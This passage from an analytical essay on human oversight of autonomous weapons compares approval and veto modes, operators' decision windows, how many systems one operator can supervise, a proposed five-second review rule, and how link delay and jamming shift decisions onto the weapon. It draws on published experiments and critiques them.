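The operator's skill does not appear in this formula because the 70% and the 5% apply only to proposals that the operator examines, and those have the same outcomes in both modes. Greater skill makes both modes safer but is no reason to prefer either. A faster operator leaves fewer proposals unexamined, so the choice of mode matters less, and the modes become identical when every proposal is examined. In approval mode, greater speed also raises the number of wrong attacks, from 3 to 6 in this example, because the operator wrongly approves some bad proposals that would otherwise have lapsed.

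The break-even ratio depends heavily on *p*. It is 999 when one proposal in a thousand is wrong, 49 when 2% are wrong, 9 when 10% are wrong, and 1 when half are wrong. This gives a captain reason to switch modes as the situation changes, even though the gun's program stays the same. Almost everything the program proposes may be a missile during an attack on the open sea, while a much larger share may be innocent in peacetime near an airport.

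The harm from a missed attack varies at least as much. If Phalanx doesn't fire at a missile, the missile may hit the ship a few seconds later, so veto mode is easy to defend unless wrong attacks would be extremely harmful. If a drone is searching for a supply lorry near a town and its operator doesn't answer, the drone can usually circle and send the request again, or somebody can find the lorry tomorrow, so the 490 "lost" attacks are mostly postponed. The loss on each is small, while a wrong attack may kill a family, and the ratio can easily exceed 49. Failing to attack a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a city is much more like the ship's case, even though the weapon may be the same drone.

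Comparing harms isn't enough to determine the right default, however. Suppose that each missile the gun doesn't engage kills ten sailors on average, and that each wrong target is an airliner with 200 people aboard. If every death counts equally, a wrong attack is 20 times as bad as a missed one, and veto mode is still the better choice because it stops 490 missiles in the unexamined half while shooting down ten airliners. Few people would accept that, and the law does not treat the deaths of sailors in combat and of airline passengers as interchangeable. The formula is better at exposing the assumptions behind a default than at justifying one. Anyone who defends veto mode for a weapon has to make assumptions about *p* and the two harms, and others can then ask what those assumptions are based on.

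The example also assumes that wrong proposals are spread evenly, which is doubtful. If the operator examines the most suspicious tracks first and reaches 15 of the 20 wrong proposals, only 5 of the 500 unexamined proposals are wrong and the break-even ratio rises to 99. But suspicious tracks may also take the longest to judge, and if the operator runs out of time on them, the ratio falls.

Mistakes also don't arrive at a steady rate. A software fault or a friendly formation on an unexpected route could make 100 proposals in a row wrong. With the same operator, the system would attack 15 of them in approval mode and 65 in veto mode. Approval limits the damage from this kind of failure because the system can attack only as fast as the operator approves, an advantage that the average figures don't show.

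That advantage disappears if the operator approves attacks without examining them. If an operator in approval mode, pressed to keep up, approves the unexamined 500 as they appear, the system attacks 13 wrong targets and loses about 25 right ones, as in veto mode. The console would still record human approval of every attack.

A system can use different defaults for different kinds of proposals. Suppose the program can sort the 500 unexamined proposals into 400 fast tracks heading for the ship, of which 1 is wrong, and 100 slower tracks, of which 9 are wrong. With veto mode for the fast tracks and approval mode for the slow ones, the ship attacks 4 wrong targets in total and loses about 116 right ones. Compared with pure approval, that is one more wrong attack and 399 fewer right targets lost. The improvement depends on the sorting being reliable, and the operator has to remember two defaults.

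### Experiments that compared the modes

The arithmetic assumes that people examine proposals equally well in both modes. Experiments suggest they may not, although the results are mixed.

In the best-known comparison, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise one, two or four simulated drones that searched for and attacked targets. Participants worked manually, in approval mode or in veto mode, with a decision aid that was either perfect or 95% reliable. Approval mode gave the best results overall, with the most targets destroyed per missile fired and the least damage to the drones. Participants were also most aware of the situation in approval mode, somewhat less aware when working manually, and least aware in veto mode. With the imperfect aid, approval took more effort than veto because participants double-checked its proposals. Approval mode is supposed to encourage this,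 but checking takes time, and an operator with more drones or less time would get through fewer proposals.

The advantage did not hold up in a second study, which Ruff published with Calhoun, Draper and others in 2004. Participants supervised two or four drones with an aid that proposed new routes and identified targets. In veto mode, the aid acted on its proposals after a set time unless someone overruled it. Approval did not produce significantly better performance, but participants made little use of the aid, so the experiment was a weak test of either default. The researchers had expected veto mode to relieve people under time pressure, but perceived workload rose with time pressure in veto mode and stayed about level in approval mode. The countdown to an automatic action may have worried participants.

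In an experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, twelve people, some of them serving military personnel, each directed four simulated drones against air defences in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the drones' weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action in a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. Occasionally a chat message removed a target from the list, and an operator who missed the message could let a drone destroy something that was no longer a target.

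Participants destroyed eight wrong targets, seven of them in the busier session. The veto group made more of these errors than two of the other three groups, even though its members had fewer tasks and scored highest on questions about the current situation. Cummings and Mitchell take this as a sign of automation bias and conclude that veto mode may not be feasible where a mistaken weapon release would have very serious consequences.

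The conclusion is sensible, but the experiment gives it little support. The differences in wrong targets between levels were not statistically significant, and each group had only three people. The group that fired everything manually also made more errors than the two middle groups, which complacency about automatic firing can't explain. None of the groups used approval mode as defined here, so the experiment provides little evidence about approving attacks. The closest group received suggestions for rearranging its schedule, but its members still armed and fired the weapons themselves. That group performed worst in the busy session, largely because its members kept asking for changes to the schedule.

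Researchers have studied approval more closely in aircraft cockpits. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while answering instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice these conflicts and let the action proceed, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. The experiment had no veto group, so it can't show whether approval is better or worse than veto, but it does show that trained professionals can approve an action without knowing what it involves.

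Olson's own review explains how this happens. Pilots of automated aircraft tend to check whether the changes they expect have happened, so they can overlook any others. On some aircraft, changing the landing runway in the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits programmed for the descent. A pilot who asked only for a new runway has no reason to look for the missing limits. Olson also describes a simulator study in which the automation loaded instructions from the ground directly into the flight computer. Pilots became less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft climbed, some assumed the autopilot was faulty and started troubleshooting it. Pilots were also slower to correct the mistake once they had approved it.

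For a weapon, the equivalent is a proposal that lets the operator approve several actions with one button, such as a strike on a vehicle, a new route for the drone, and permission to attack a second vehicle if the first has gone. The operator may examine the first vehicle carefully and never consider the second. In the worked example, this proposal would count as "examined", but the 70% chance of catching an error would not apply to every part of it.

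People's preferences between the modes are a poor guide to choosing one. *Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred approval, mostly because it kept them in control. Their preference moved towards veto when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was less critical. A veto default makes sense for less critical tasks, where a wrong action does less harm, but adopting it because of workload is riskier. Busy operators examine fewer proposals, so more actions go ahead unchecked, and the wrong ones are just as harmful as they would be if the operator had time.

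Temperament may also affect the choice. In one experiment that Ruff and Calhoun summarise, participants could set the level of automation for an image-analysis task themselves. Highly extraverted people chose veto mode and less extraverted people chose approval, and the correlation was very strong. The share of wrong proposals and the harm from a missed attack don't depend on who is on watch, so a commander has good reason to set the default for a weapon before the shift begins.

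## How much time an operator has, and for how many systems

The operator in the worked example had time to examine half of a thousand proposals. Whether a real operator could do so depends on how long each decision window lasts, how long a judgment takes, and how many windows are open at once.

### The window when a missile is coming

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile at distance *D*, flying straight at the ship at a constant speed *v*. The ship has to hit it no closer than distance *K*, so that debris doesn't reach the ship and there is some margin for error. The missile gets to that point after (*D* − *K*)/*v* seconds. An interceptor with speed *u* needs *K*/*u* seconds to fly there, so it has to leave the ship that much earlier. The operator also has nothing to judge until the radar has formed a track, which takes *t* seconds. Subtracting both from the missile's flight time gives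 the decision window:

window = (*D* − *K*)/*v* − *t* − *K*/*u*

In a hypothetical example with round numbers, a ship detects a missile 25 km away, takes 10 seconds to form a track, and intercepts the missile 5 km away with an interceptor that averages 900 metres a second. A missile at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, takes about 67 seconds to fly from 25 km to 5 km. Forming the track takes 10 of those seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 5.6, so the operator has about 51 seconds. A missile at 900 metres a second covers the same distance in about 22 seconds, which leaves the operator about 7.

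Tripling the missile's speed therefore cuts the window to less than a seventh of its length, because establishing the track and getting the interceptor to the missile take as long as before. At about 1,290 metres a second the window disappears, and the ship has to fire the moment it has a track. Any delay in showing the track to the operator or passing on the order shortens the window further.

Changing one assumption at a time shows what would give the operator more time:

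| Change | Window at 300 m/s | Window at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 s | 7 s |
| Detect the missile at 50 km | 134 s | 34 s |
| Form the track in 5 s | 56 s | 12 s |
| Double the interceptor's speed | 54 s | 9 s |
| Hit the missile at 2 km | 64 s | 13 s |

Earlier detection helps most, but it is often the hardest change to make. A missile that skims the sea stays below the horizon for much of its flight, where even a more powerful radar on the same mast can't detect it. The ship would need a report from an aircraft or another ship closer to the missile. Letting the faster missile come within 2 km gains about 6 seconds, but it would then be only about 2 seconds from the ship, too close for a second attempt if the interceptor misses.

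If four missiles arrive together and the operator needs 8 seconds to judge each track, judging all four takes 32 seconds. That fits within a 51-second window, but a 7-second window closes before the operator has judged even one. With these numbers, one person can judge all four only if the missiles fly slower than about 420 metres a second. A second operator would help against somewhat faster missiles, but adding operators would not help with the 7-second window, because each judgment takes 8 seconds.

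The formula gives the longest window the operator could have. In approval mode, the operator can use all of it. In veto mode, the window closes when the program fires, so a program that fires as soon as it has a track leaves no window, however far away the missile is. Firing early is useful because it leaves time for another interceptor. The time for a veto therefore depends partly on a software setting. The program could hold fire until the last useful moment if the crew valued the check more than the second shot.

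The operator has more time with slower objects, which are also less likely to be hostile. An airliner flying towards the ship at 250 metres a second would leave about 64 seconds, but a fast friendly fighter would leave much less.

### When the hurry is a choice

Small drones fly much more slowly than missiles, but a gun defending against them may not detect them until they are close. The US Marine Corps selected the Bullfrog weapon for this job in July 2026. According to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a commentary by the law lecturer Elliot Winter, it detects and tracks aerial threats such as drones and automatically aims firearms at them. Winter presents it as an example of an autonomous weapon already in the field, but automatic aiming isn't enough to establish that, because an operator might still select each target and fire.

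An operator may have time for that against a single drone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that such a gun detects a drone 1 km away, needs 3 seconds to form a track, and has to hit the drone at 200 metres with bullets that average 800 metres a second. If the drone flies at 30 metres a second, the operator has about 23 seconds, enough to judge two drones at 8 seconds each. Judging ten drones that arrive together would take 80 seconds. For a gun like this, the pressure to use veto mode comes more from the number of drones than from their speed.

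An operator whose loitering munition is circling above a parked lorry is under no such pressure. The operator can strike at any time until the lorry leaves or the munition runs low on fuel, which could take more than two hours for a weapon with the Harpy's endurance. There is usually time to spend another minute looking for people near the lorry. Sometimes the deadline is real, for instance if the lorry is a rocket launcher preparing to fire or if jamming is about to cut the radio link. But a commander who wants more strikes per hour can rush the operator even when there is no deadline, and so can an engineer who programs an arbitrary ten-second countdown into the console.

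Some deadlines that seem physical are actually set by an operator's orders or equipment. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an essay from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, opens with an imagined officer aboard a destroyer. Her console shows with 94% confidence that a fast attack boat is closing on a carrier group, and she approves the strike with no time to ask about the other 6%. But a boat doing 40 knots takes about eight minutes to cover 10 km. Unless the boat is about to launch a missile, the officer has time to ask, and her orders or her console prevent her from using it.

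### How long a person takes

An operator has to notice the proposal, understand the situation, decide, and act within the time available. Researchers have measured these steps most thoroughly in drivers who take back control from an automated car, and ARI relies on that work because there is so little research on weapons.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from an alert, or the appearance of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds, but the means for individual groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in low-urgency ones. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds, while drivers who had already taken over once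 responded a second faster. In a handful of studies, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to an alert with sound or vibration than to one that was only visual.

These figures show how quickly people acted, which isn't the same as how long they needed, since people tend to use the time they have. In the experiment with the slowest average, drivers had a 60-second countdown to when they had to be in control, and they took about 20 seconds. In another, drivers braked 0.87 seconds after seeing a red stop sign. Two members of the team, Martens and Zhang (2020), cautioned in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the analysis measured the time of a takeover and not its quality, and that some individuals could have been much slower than the averages. In an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton that EE World describes, takeovers in non-critical conditions took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

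A driver can also act before understanding much. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, cite a simulator study in which drivers looked up about half a second after an alert, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked the mirrors after about 3. To see how quickly understanding follows, Lu and his colleagues showed 34 people animated motorway scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, with four or six other cars. After each video, participants placed the cars on a map and marked which were going faster or slower than their own. Their errors in position stopped shrinking once they had watched for 7 to 12 seconds, but their errors in speed were still shrinking at 20 seconds.

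Operators also need time to anticipate hazards that haven't appeared yet. In a simulator experiment reported in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), drivers spent more than a minute on another task without looking at the road, then took back control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a possible hazard. People who had been driving throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards than those who had 4 seconds. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who had been driving throughout.

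Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommended warning times from 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies they could compare, drivers began to act after 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended warning time was 6 seconds longer. Extra time eventually stops helping, and a very early warning can seem like a false alarm. They therefore propose that the car predict how long each driver will take in the current situation and add a margin, instead of giving everyone the same warning time.

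These results apply only partly to weapons. A sailor on watch may have been following a track for a minute before the program proposes an attack, and so needs less time to catch up than a driver who was reading. Military crews also rehearse, and the driving studies suggest that even one previous takeover makes people faster. But the driver has an easier decision. The alert usually means that something is wrong, so the driver only has to work out how to respond, whereas an operator asked to approve an attack has to work out whether the machine is right. The driver can also look at the road, while the operator may see only a symbol drawn by the same program, and checking it might mean calling another ship.

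The driving research shows that a quick response is weak evidence of a considered one. An operator could easily press a button within the 7-second window for the faster missile and still have understood very little of what was on the screen. The research can't establish whether 8 seconds is enough to judge a radar track.

### How many machines one person can supervise

According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and military operations, the US research agency DARPA reported in 2019 that military drones needed at least one operator each. Armed forces would like to reverse this and have one operator supervise many. The usual estimate of how many comes from research on ground robots and uses two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the operator then needs to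 restore it. The limit is

number of systems = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can go 60 seconds without attention and then needs 15 seconds of it, one operator can supervise five such drones. After dealing with the first, the operator has 60 seconds before that drone needs help again, which is enough time to deal with the other four.

This leaves the operator no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Three drones would keep the operator in this example busy 60% of the time, and four would take 80%, so the practical limit is three.

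The formula also assumes that the drones need help one after another and that the operator notices at once. Cummings and Mitchell drop these assumptions by adding waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. If each drone waits 15 seconds on average before the operator gets to it, the limit in the example falls from five to three, before allowing for any rest.

They estimated the effect with data from the experiment with four simulated drones described earlier. Including waiting time lowered the predicted limit by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the computer did, with the smallest reduction in the veto mode group. Operators' failure to notice that a drone needed them accounted for 63% of waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. The rest of the time, drones were waiting in a queue or waiting while the operator worked out a solution and sent it. These percentages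 are rough because the groups were small and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. The finding that automatic firing didn't eliminate the waiting is more useful, because veto mode is supposed to free the operator from this limit.

An operator can supervise many more machines when they need little help. Cummings and Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel who redirected simulated missiles to urgent targets while doing other tasks. Participants supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and their performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16. The job became possible when the Tomahawk was changed so that crews could redirect it after launch. Cummings gives the missile's range as more than 1,000 miles. At the speed of an airliner, a flight of that length takes about two hours, and for most of that time nobody has to do anything.

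The number of systems one operator can safely oversee depends on how many need attention at once. The same person might manage a dozen missiles in cruise but fail with four that reach their targets at the same time. A commander who assigns operators based on the average workload will have too few when the weapons are about to strike.

A more serious problem is that the formula measures how many machines a person can keep working, but gives little indication of how well that person judges their targets. If the operator spends 7.5 seconds on each drone instead of 15, the limit rises from five to nine, whether the operator has become more skilful or has stopped checking. In veto mode, an operator who never looks at a proposal has an interaction time near zero, so according to the formula they can supervise an almost unlimited number of weapons.

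### Commanding a swarm as one unit

Operators have supervised the most systems in experiments where they give orders to groups. DARPA's OFFSET programme tested swarms of small air and ground robots in mock towns at US Army training sites. In its final trial, in November 2021, one team gave a single commander up to 139 drones and 44 ground vehicles, plus simulated ones. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that a single human can.

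The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town with the robots in it. Much of the work was already in a mission plan, which the commander started in stages. To add a task, such as searching the outside of a building, the commander could choose particular robots or a group, or let the software pick suitable robots nearby. The robots then planned their own routes, and the drones flew back when their batteries ran low. Giving an order to twenty robots took about as much effort as giving it to two, so the number of robots could grow without a proportional rise in interaction time.

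Sensors on the commander's body helped to estimate workload every five seconds. Only 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates were above the threshold for overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. Adams told Mobility Engineering that the overload lasted "just for a few minutes at a time". Such short periods may not matter when robots are searching a town, since they can carry on with what they were doing, but in missile defence a few minutes is longer than every window in the table above.

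The trial demonstrated impressive coordination in a real built environment, with failing radios and cold hands. But both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on it since 2017. The headset prevented eye tracking, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model, even though much of the job was visual. Other people helped the commander by watching the robots for safety, changing batteries and running the software that distributed orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another account of OFFSET trials, lists five roles in its human team, including a commander who didn't directly command the swarm and an engineer who monitored the health of individual robots.

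The trial also hardly tested target identification. DARPA used printed tags to represent hostile fighters, non-combatants, bombs and other things, and the robots read each tag with their cameras and looked up its meaning. The tags removed the need to identify fighters, which would have been the hardest part of the mission in a real town.

An operator who had to judge each target would soon run out of time. If each of 100 drones finds one possible target every ten minutes, the operator receives a proposal every 6 seconds on average. At 8 seconds per judgment, the backlog grows from the start. Keeping each operator busy less than 70% of the time would take two people, if the proposals arrive at an even rate. Giving the whole swarm one order, such as to attack any launcher in the valley, reduces the work to a single decision. But then nobody judges the individual launchers, and the operator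 knows no more about each target than a person who launches a Harpy.

An operator can command movement by group and still judge attacks individually. The operator could send 100 drones to search a valley with one order, while each drone waits for approval before it strikes. The number of drones in the air would then depend on how well they fly themselves, and the number of attacks would depend on how many people were available to judge them. This is slower than letting the swarm attack by itself, and many of the drones would circle while they waited.

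Even a stop or a change of plan can be harder to time with a swarm. Kolling (2017), in an overview of how people interact with swarms, explains that many swarms need time to settle after an order, and that a new order can disturb the process. A correction may then work better if the operator waits before sending it, but waiting uses up the time left to decide. The effect concerns how robots arrange themselves, so it is less of a reason to delay an order to hold fire.

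### A minimum review time

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would apply by default to attacks on people and on platforms such as vehicles or ships. It would exclude systems that shoot down incoming munitions, including the Israeli Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles from rockets and anti-tank missiles. Commanders could waive the delay for operational need or require a longer one.

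ARI bases the number on two bodies of research. It takes a lower bound of about three seconds from studies of drivers, because people can't build even minimal awareness in less time. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. The upper bound comes from research on identifying friends and enemies in combat, where position reports that were about ten seconds late made identification significantly worse.

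The upper bound confuses the age of information with the time an operator spends studying it. A ten-second-old position report is out of date, but an operator who studies a live picture for ten seconds learns more. The driving research supports a figure higher than five seconds. Lu's participants needed at least 7 seconds to learn where a few cars were, and Liang and colleagues report findings that drivers still have low awareness after 7 seconds. ARI's own example also supports a higher figure. By its account, a Patriot operator had less than ten seconds before the battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, and couldn't use that time to override the system. ARI concedes that a five-second rule wouldn't fix this, and argues only that it could make a fix possible.

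The rule also has a loophole if the clock runs separately for each recommendation. Twenty targets recommended together could all be attacked five seconds later, when the operator has had an average of a quarter of a second to consider each. To prevent this, the rule would need to set a minimum time between each operator's attacks. Even with a five-second minimum, one person could approve 720 attacks an hour.

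Opponents of a minimum can reply that it gives an advantage to any enemy without one, and ARI accepts that this would happen if China or Russia fielded weapons that attack at machine speed. How much the advantage matters depends on the fight. The rule excludes incoming missiles, which at 900 metres a second would fly 4.5 km in five seconds. The delay would hardly matter against a parked lorry, but it could decide a duel between two armed vehicles that discover each other at the same moment, or an air-defence battery's fight with an aircraft. ARI estimates that Aegis and Patriot allow only a few seconds for supervision, so these existing systems might need a waiver from the start to fire at aircraft.

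Delay could also accumulate over a campaign. One person reviewing 200 targets for five seconds each would need about 17 minutes, and an enemy that reviewed none would finish sooner. But ten reviewers would need less than two minutes, so a force with enough staff can avoid most of the delay. Delay is the strongest objection to human review when a few seconds can decide an exchange of fire, but it is a much weaker one when the targets will still be there in a minute.

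The exceptions answer much of the objection, but they also mean that the rule mostly applies where the situation already allows five seconds. The rule could still help there by stopping engineers and commanders from creating unnecessary time pressure. That would depend on how freely commanders granted waivers, and a force that believed its enemy was faster would always have a reason to grant them.

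Other proposals don't give a number. JURIST cites a survey of such proposals by the legal scholar Amanda Musco Eklund, which includes "sufficient time for deliberation" and the ability to intervene "at any point in time". Sufficient time is the right aim, but an inspector can't check it without knowing how long a particular weapon and task require. An armed force could find out by mixing known errors into realistic exercises and measuring how long trained crews need to catch, say, nine out of ten. It could then prevent the system from sending proposals any faster than that. The time needed would differ between a radar on a hilltop and a lorry in a town, and for some weapons it would probably be much longer than five seconds.

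## Delayed and lost communications

A five-second review is useful only if the operator sees a current picture and the weapon receives the operator's decision in time. A radio link delays both the picture and the decision, and sometimes fails altogether.

### Where the delay comes from

When something happens in front of a remote vehicle, the vehicle responds only after seven stages, each of which takes time. The camera captures a frame, a processor compresses it, a link transmits it and a screen displays it. The operator then responds, the link carries the command back, and the vehicle's brakes or control surfaces begin to act.

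Distance sets a minimum delay for sending a picture to the operator and a command back. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, orbits about 35,800 km up. A picture relayed through it travels at least 71,600 km, which takes about 0.24 seconds at the speed of light, and the command takes as long to return. The exchange takes at least about 0.48 seconds, not counting processing or the human response. A satellite in a lower orbit or a direct radio link can reduce this delay, but faster computers can't.

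With invented but plausible figures for the other stages, a vehicle driving at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) covers 30 metres before it starts to respond:

| Stage | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 0.05 s | 1 m |
| Encoding | 0.10 s | 2 m |
| Transmission by satellite | 0.24 s | 4.8 m |
| Display | 0.06 s | 1.2 m |
| Human response | 0.70 s | 14 m |
| Return command by satellite | 0.24 s | 4.8 m |
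| Actuation | 0.11 s | 2.2 m |
| Total | 1.50 s | 30 m |

If the vehicle then slows by 8 metres per second every second, it needs another 25 metres to stop. The human response time of 0.7 seconds is also optimistic, since it applies to an operator who is watching and knows what to do. With the average of 2.72 seconds from the studies of automated cars, the vehicle would cover about 70 metres before braking.

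Real systems can have longer delays than the 0.8 seconds in this example, and the network isn't always the main cause. In a trial of remote driving over a mobile network, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports delays of up to 0.75 seconds between a steering command and the vehicle's response, mostly because of the vehicle's control system and steering. The researchers considered the setup safe only below 20 km/h, a speed at which the car travels about 4 metres in 0.75 seconds. In military networks, ARI points out, data often waits in buffers or has to travel to a distant computer because the equipment at the front lacks the processing power.

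Variable delays are harder to handle than steady ones because the operator can't learn how far ahead to aim. The review *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that long and variable delay makes effective remote operation nearly impossible. In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025), a paralysed participant drove a real car remotely through a brain implant. On one course, the lag between a command and the visible movement averaged 1.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.53. A car moving at 20 metres a second would travel between 16 and 37 metres during a lag within one standard deviation of that average.

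### How a stop command can arrive too late

Suppose a drone starts a dive on a parked lorry from 500 metres away, at 50 metres a second. It would hit after 10 seconds, but it can still turn away if it begins the turn within the first 8, while it is at least 100 metres from the lorry. A person walks up to the lorry 7 seconds into the dive. The operator sees this 0.45 seconds later and presses the abort button after another 0.7. The drone begins to respond 0.35 seconds after that, at 8.5 seconds, which is half a second too late even though the link worked without fault and the operator reacted quickly. Without the link's 0.8 seconds of delay, the same reaction would have saved the person with 0.3 seconds to spare.

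If the operator instead needs 2.72 seconds to respond, anything that happens more than about 4.5 seconds into the dive comes too late for the operator to stop the attack in response. That period makes up more than half of the dive.

The delay also makes it hard to tell whether a command has worked. In this example, the screen shows the drone continuing its dive for 0.8 seconds after the operator presses abort, even if the drone obeys as soon as it can. The operator may press again or switch to another control, believing the first command failed. If pressing the button twice cancels the abort, the second press could restart the attack. A console can prevent this by showing separately that the operator has sent the command, that the drone has received it, and that it has begun to turn.

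Old information is a problem even when nobody needs to stop an action. ARI describes ten-second-old position reports as harmful to combat identification. In ten seconds, an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second would be 2.5 km from its displayed position. If two aircraft are less than 2.5 km apart, the operator may mistake one for the other.

### Measured effects on remote operators

People cope well with small delays. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) tested 29 students driving a simulated car through a town with pedestrians, traffic lights and other vehicles. Raising the delay from 50 to 150 milliseconds, a typical figure for 4G and 5G networks, did not significantly worsen their driving or increase their workload. With only 29 participants, however, a small effect could have gone undetected,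 and an earlier study cited in the paper found more sharp steering at 150 milliseconds than at 50, and more still at 250.

In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to steer a simulated robot along a route with a joystick, and delayed their commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds. Speed and accuracy both first dropped significantly at delays between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain recordings changed earlier, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, in a way that other research associates with greater mental workload, so the participants may have been working harder before their driving got worse.

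Chen and colleagues suggest a maximum delay of 400 milliseconds, partly because brain signals did not change significantly beyond that point. This limit seems too high, since performance had already dropped at a delay of 300 milliseconds, and the signals may have leveled off only because people had no more effort to give.

In a simulator study by Brudnak, which Musicant and colleagues summarise, a half-second delay cut the speed of a remotely driven ground vehicle by 30% and increased its deviation from the path by 148%. A *predictive display*, which draws the vehicle at its estimated current position, recovered most of the lost speed, but the vehicle still strayed about 61% further from the path than with no delay.

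Predictive aids help less when the surroundings are changing. A display can predict the vehicle's position from its speed and the operator's commands, but it can't show a pedestrian who stepped into the road after the camera took the picture. Even when the surroundings are still, these aids don't fully make up for delay. In *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization*, people used a remote surgical robot to move pegs between positions. At a delay of 900 milliseconds, a predictive aid made them 13.6% faster, but they still took about 242 seconds, longer than the 202 seconds they took without the aid at 600 milliseconds.

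Operators who can't adapt to a delay can slow down instead. *High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration of Indoor Environments* describes early experiments in which Ferrell found that people made a small movement, waited to see the result, and then made the next one. The time a task took grew in proportion to the delay. Held and colleagues found that people essentially could not adjust their movements to a delay of even 0.3 seconds. Moving and waiting works for a robot arm in a laboratory, but not for a diving drone, which can't stop while its operator waits to see the result.

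Most of these experiments measured steering, which needs constant small corrections. A supervisor who only approves or stops an attack sends far fewer commands, so a delay of 300 milliseconds may matter only near the end of the decision window. Letting the machine steer itself therefore solves much of the problem the experiments found, which gives designers a reason to do it even when nobody is interfering with the link.

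The steering program has to run on the vehicle to give its full benefit, because a program at the operator's end of the link receives the same delayed pictures as a person. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) examines this arrangement with software that keeps a vehicle in its lane using delayed video, and reports that performance degrades nonlinearly under latency. Replacing the operator with such a program would remove the 0.7 seconds of human response in the table above, but the other 0.8 seconds would remain.

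### Why jamming moves decisions onto the weapon

A jammer transmits on the frequencies a receiver is using, so that the receiver can't pick out the real signal. Being closer to the receiver than the operator gives the jammer an advantage, because the strength of a radio signal in open air falls with the square of the distance. If an operator is 10 km from a drone and an equally powerful jammer is 1 km from it, the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger when it reaches the drone. If the jammer is 200 metres away, its signal is 2,500 times stronger.

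Aerials that point at the operator, signals that hop between frequencies, and relay drones can partly compensate for a weak link. But an enemy is likely to put jammers near valuable targets, so the link tends to be weakest just before impact, when the operator has the best view of the target and the most reason to call off the attack.

The two directions of the link can also fail separately. The drone receives commands close to the jammer, while the operator receives video 10 km away, where the jammer's signal is much weaker. The operator may therefore see an attack clearly but be unable to stop it. A jammer near the operator can cause the opposite failure, where the drone still receives commands but the operator can't see what it is doing.

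Radio jamming is a reason to give weapons more autonomy, but designers can sometimes connect the weapon to its operator by cable instead. A cable limits range and can snag or break. The Department of Defense's autonomy directive does not cover wire-guided munitions that an operator guides manually.

The simplest onboard remedy is guidance, in which the operator marks a lorry on the screen and software keeps it in the centre of the camera's view until impact. If a drone flying at 30 metres a second loses its link 300 metres from the lorry, it flies without supervision for 10 seconds, with the lorry the operator selected in view the whole time.

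Guidance is not enough when jamming reaches further out. If the same drone loses its link 6 km away, it must fly for another 200 seconds, during which a lorry moving at 10 metres a second could travel 2 km. The operator may never have seen the lorry through the drone's camera, in which case the software has no image of it to follow and can only look for something that resembles a lorry. Designers who add this capability to cope with a lost link therefore also let the drone select its own target.

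Operation Spiderweb's drones and the Russian V2U fit this progression. The Spiderweb drones could fly on without a signal towards targets their operators had selected, while the V2U can select its own, according to Ukrainian intelligence. Both reports describe what the drones can do, but not how often they work. A useful record would include how many drones lost their links, how far they were from their targets at the time, and how many then hit the marked target, hit something else, or missed everything. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise an 80% hit rate after link loss without disclosing whether the other 20% hit empty fields or buses.

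### What a system does when the link breaks

A drone first has to distinguish a failed link from an operator who is watching without sending commands. The operator's station can send a short automatic message, called a *heartbeat*, perhaps twice a second. If none arrives for three seconds, the drone treats the link as lost. At 50 metres a second, it travels 150 metres in that time. A longer limit would let it fly further without supervision, but a shorter one would make it react to brief fades in the signal.

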